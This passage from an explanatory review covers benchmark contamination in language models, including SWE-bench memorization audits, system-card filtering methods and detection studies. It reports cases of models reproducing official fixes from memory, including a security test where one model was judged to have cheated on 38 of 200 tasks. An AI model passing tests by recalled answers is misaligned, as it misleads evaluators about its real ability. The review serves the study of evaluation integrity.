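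The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorization. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini described the issue and reproduced the official change, including its line numbers. That is hard to explain unless it had memorized the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a passage that the fix deletes, including its comment. But that passage was in the project's earlier code, which a model can read during the test anyway. GPT-5.2 produced the line from the Django example above after a hint that mentioned the missing username. OpenAI calls this the exact official change, but GPT-5.2 put the line before the code that looks for a username elsewhere, while the official fix puts it after.

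OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how many points it added. It does show how recall could help. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this option around version 4.1. The model may have learned that from Django's release notes without ever seeing the benchmark, but it would still have an advantage over a model that knew only what the task provides.

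OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete official solution.

### Anthropic's memorization filter

Anthropic continued to report SWE-bench Verified scores and tried to remove the tasks its models might have memorized. Its *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two checks. One is a fixed rule that flags a solution if it repeats a substantial amount of comment text from the official solution. Comments are notes for human readers and don't affect how a program runs, so a task rarely dictates their wording.

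In the other check, a Claude model compares each solution with the official one and estimates the probability of memorization. It looks for copied code where other approaches were possible, and is instructed to ignore overlap that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic removed a task if either check flagged any attempt by any of the models it compared. At a probability threshold of 0.7, this removed 8 to 15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column of the table subtracts those 3.5 points from the original lead.

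| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | at least 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | at least 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | at least 6.0 |

Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, whereas OpenAI had argued six weeks earlier that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some difficult tasks that the older models couldn't solve, because when it put the flagged tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same.

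OpenAI's count of flawed tasks provides a rough test of the two positions. A model that solved all 500 tasks except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. Opus 4.6 scored below that, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which means it failed about 30.5 tasks on average. Even if all of those failures were on flawed tasks, it solved at least 51 of the 82. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is about 65 tasks, so most of that lead could come from tasks whose tests require something the issue leaves out.

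OpenAI accepts that Mythos Preview may have inferred some of these requirements from each project's conventions. But if the model recalled a required name and generated the rest of the code itself, Anthropic's checks would find little copied text. OpenAI's criticism therefore remains plausible for SWE-bench Verified even after the filtering. Anthropic's conclusion has better support on SWE-bench Pro, where the lead is larger and OpenAI found less recall. Anthropic also reports similar gains on private coding tests, which is stronger evidence than the filter because those tasks were not in any training data.

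Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, followed in June. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. For memorization, the card refers readers to the April screening, which covered earlier models. By the same calculation as before, Mythos 5 solved at least 59 of the 82 flawed tasks. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for the newer Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the card for the next version in November.

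In a separate test of whether Fable 5 could write secure code, the security company Endor Labs judged that the model had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always by reproducing the project's own fix from memory. An earlier model's results are therefore a poor substitute for screening a new one.

### Contamination without verbatim output

Checks for copied text work only if the model reproduces the text. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested a related method that needs only a model's output. The method generates the most likely answer and 50 random ones, then counts how many of the random answers differ from the most likely one by no more than 5% of their length. If many are that close, the model has probably memorized an answer.

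Sela trained Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters on data that included 1, 5 or 10 copies of certain test questions and their solutions. For the largest model, the table shows how accurately two methods separated these questions from others in GSM8K. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Parameters trained | Copies of each question | Similarity of answers | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
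| 0.2% | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| 5.9% | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 5.9% | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| all | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| all | 10 | 96% | 100% |

The similarity check worked only when training was intensive enough to make the model repeat itself. Across three benchmarks, the check exceeded 55% accuracy in 7 of 27 conditions, while the loss did so in 26. Sela chose each threshold using the same questions that measured accuracy, which inflates the results for both methods. The similarity check's failures are still convincing, because it failed even with the best threshold. Larger models memorize more easily, so the check may work better on them. The loss can't always be used instead, because it requires probabilities that developers of closed models often don't provide.

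Training a model to reason can make its responses vary more. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, which a model can reach through many explanations. The model may therefore write a different explanation each time, even for a question it trained on.

Written reasoning can also hide the effect of memorization on accuracy. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) prevented models from reasoning by starting the response with "The final answer is", so that the model had to answer immediately. They compared original questions with altered versions that require the same steps but have different wording and numbers. One original question asks for the average number of pages in each of six books, if the stack is 12 inches thick and 80 pages make an inch (the answer is 160). The altered version has five notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages per inch.

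They first tested Qwen2.5-Math, an Alibaba model whose developers had disclosed training it on GSM8K's training questions. The table shows its accuracy on 500 of those questions.

| Version of the questions | Immediate answer | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.8% | 95.8% |
| New wording, same numbers | 42.0% | 94.6% |
| New wording, new numbers | 33.4% | 96.2% |

When the model had to answer at once, it did 12.4 points better on the original questions than on those with new numbers. Most of this advantage remained when only the wording changed, so the method can detect soft contamination. In a control on GSM1k, a similar set of problems that appeared after the model's training, the difference was only 1.5 points, which makes it unlikely that the new numbers were simply harder to calculate with.

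With full reasoning, the gap between the original and altered questions disappeared. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning masks memorization. It also means that the model didn't need to have seen the original questions to get its high score. The method detects that a model trained on a test, but this doesn't show that the model's ordinary score is too high.

Contamination can raise the ordinary score too. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on paraphrases of half the questions in Omni-MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose significantly on the original versions of those questions and stayed about the same on the other half. The training data didn't contain the original wording, so the gain didn't depend on memorizing it.

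To judge whether a gap could be chance, the researchers calculate a "contamination confidence". They start from the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no contamination:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), for p below 1/e

confidence = B / (B + 1)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71. The name "confidence" is misleading because the value is an upper limit, calculated from B, the strongest evidence for contamination that the p-value could represent. It also assumes a 50% prior probability of contamination.

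Lan and colleagues can't write the start of a closed model's response, so they instructed these models to give only the answer. GPT-4o scored 55.7% on GSM8K's test questions and 53.0% on the altered ones, with a confidence of 0.855. The researchers call the contamination definitive, but a gap of less than three points and a confidence of at most 0.855 don't justify that. The evidence is stronger for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where the gap was 5.1 points and the confidence 0.984. GPT-5.1 showed no significant gap on either test. Its developers may have filtered its training data better, as the researchers suggest, or it may have memorized the answers too weakly for this method to detect.

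### Rewritten and disguised tests

Evaluators can change the test instead of looking for traces of memorization. GSM1k, an early example from 2024, is a set of new problems written in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored clearly lower on it than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time showed little difference. LingOly-TOO, from 2025, disguises puzzles about little-known languages by consistently replacing letters with others. The logic stays the same, but models can no longer recognize the language, and they generally scored lower on the disguised versions.

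Some of that drop may come from the disguise, because unfamiliar strings are harder for a language model to process whether or not it memorized the original, as in Haddadi and Teahan's experiment with shifted letters.

Anthropic's April system card includes a test with rewritten questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers, because Anthropic had found most of the original questions and answers in its training data. Anthropic changed 100 questions or charts so that the right answer was different, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the changed versions. This suggests memorization added little to their original scores, but the new versions may have been slightly easier, which would hide a small effect. Anthropic left out the score for another benchmark, MMMU-Pro,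 because it found many of the images in its training data and couldn't easily write equivalent questions.

A model that hasn't memorized a question can also answer it correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks. They compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-1.7B had the same overall accuracy either way, but the two results differed for 23% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer.

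On GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell by 2.35 points, and its results differed for 17.7% of questions. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, about 10% of questions went from right to wrong and 7.7% from wrong to right. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorizing the original wording can't explain the changes from wrong to right, and that sensitivity to wording can therefore look like contamination.

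Their finding is a good reason not to treat a single lost answer as evidence of memorization, but a fall in average accuracy is still informative. If the original wording were no more familiar to a model than a random paraphrase, rewording should gain about as many correct answers as it loses, so a consistent drop means the original has some advantage. On GSM8K, all 13 models had average accuracy 3.3 to 6.4 points lower across the different wordings than on the original.

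The advantage could come from memorization or from errors in some of the paraphrases. When people reviewed a sample of the GSM8K paraphrases, they disagreed in 7.6% of cases with the automatic check of whether the meaning had stayed the same. Errors at that rate could account for much of the drop. Paraphrasing GSM1k the same way would help separate the two explanations, because models trained before its release can't have memorized its original wording.
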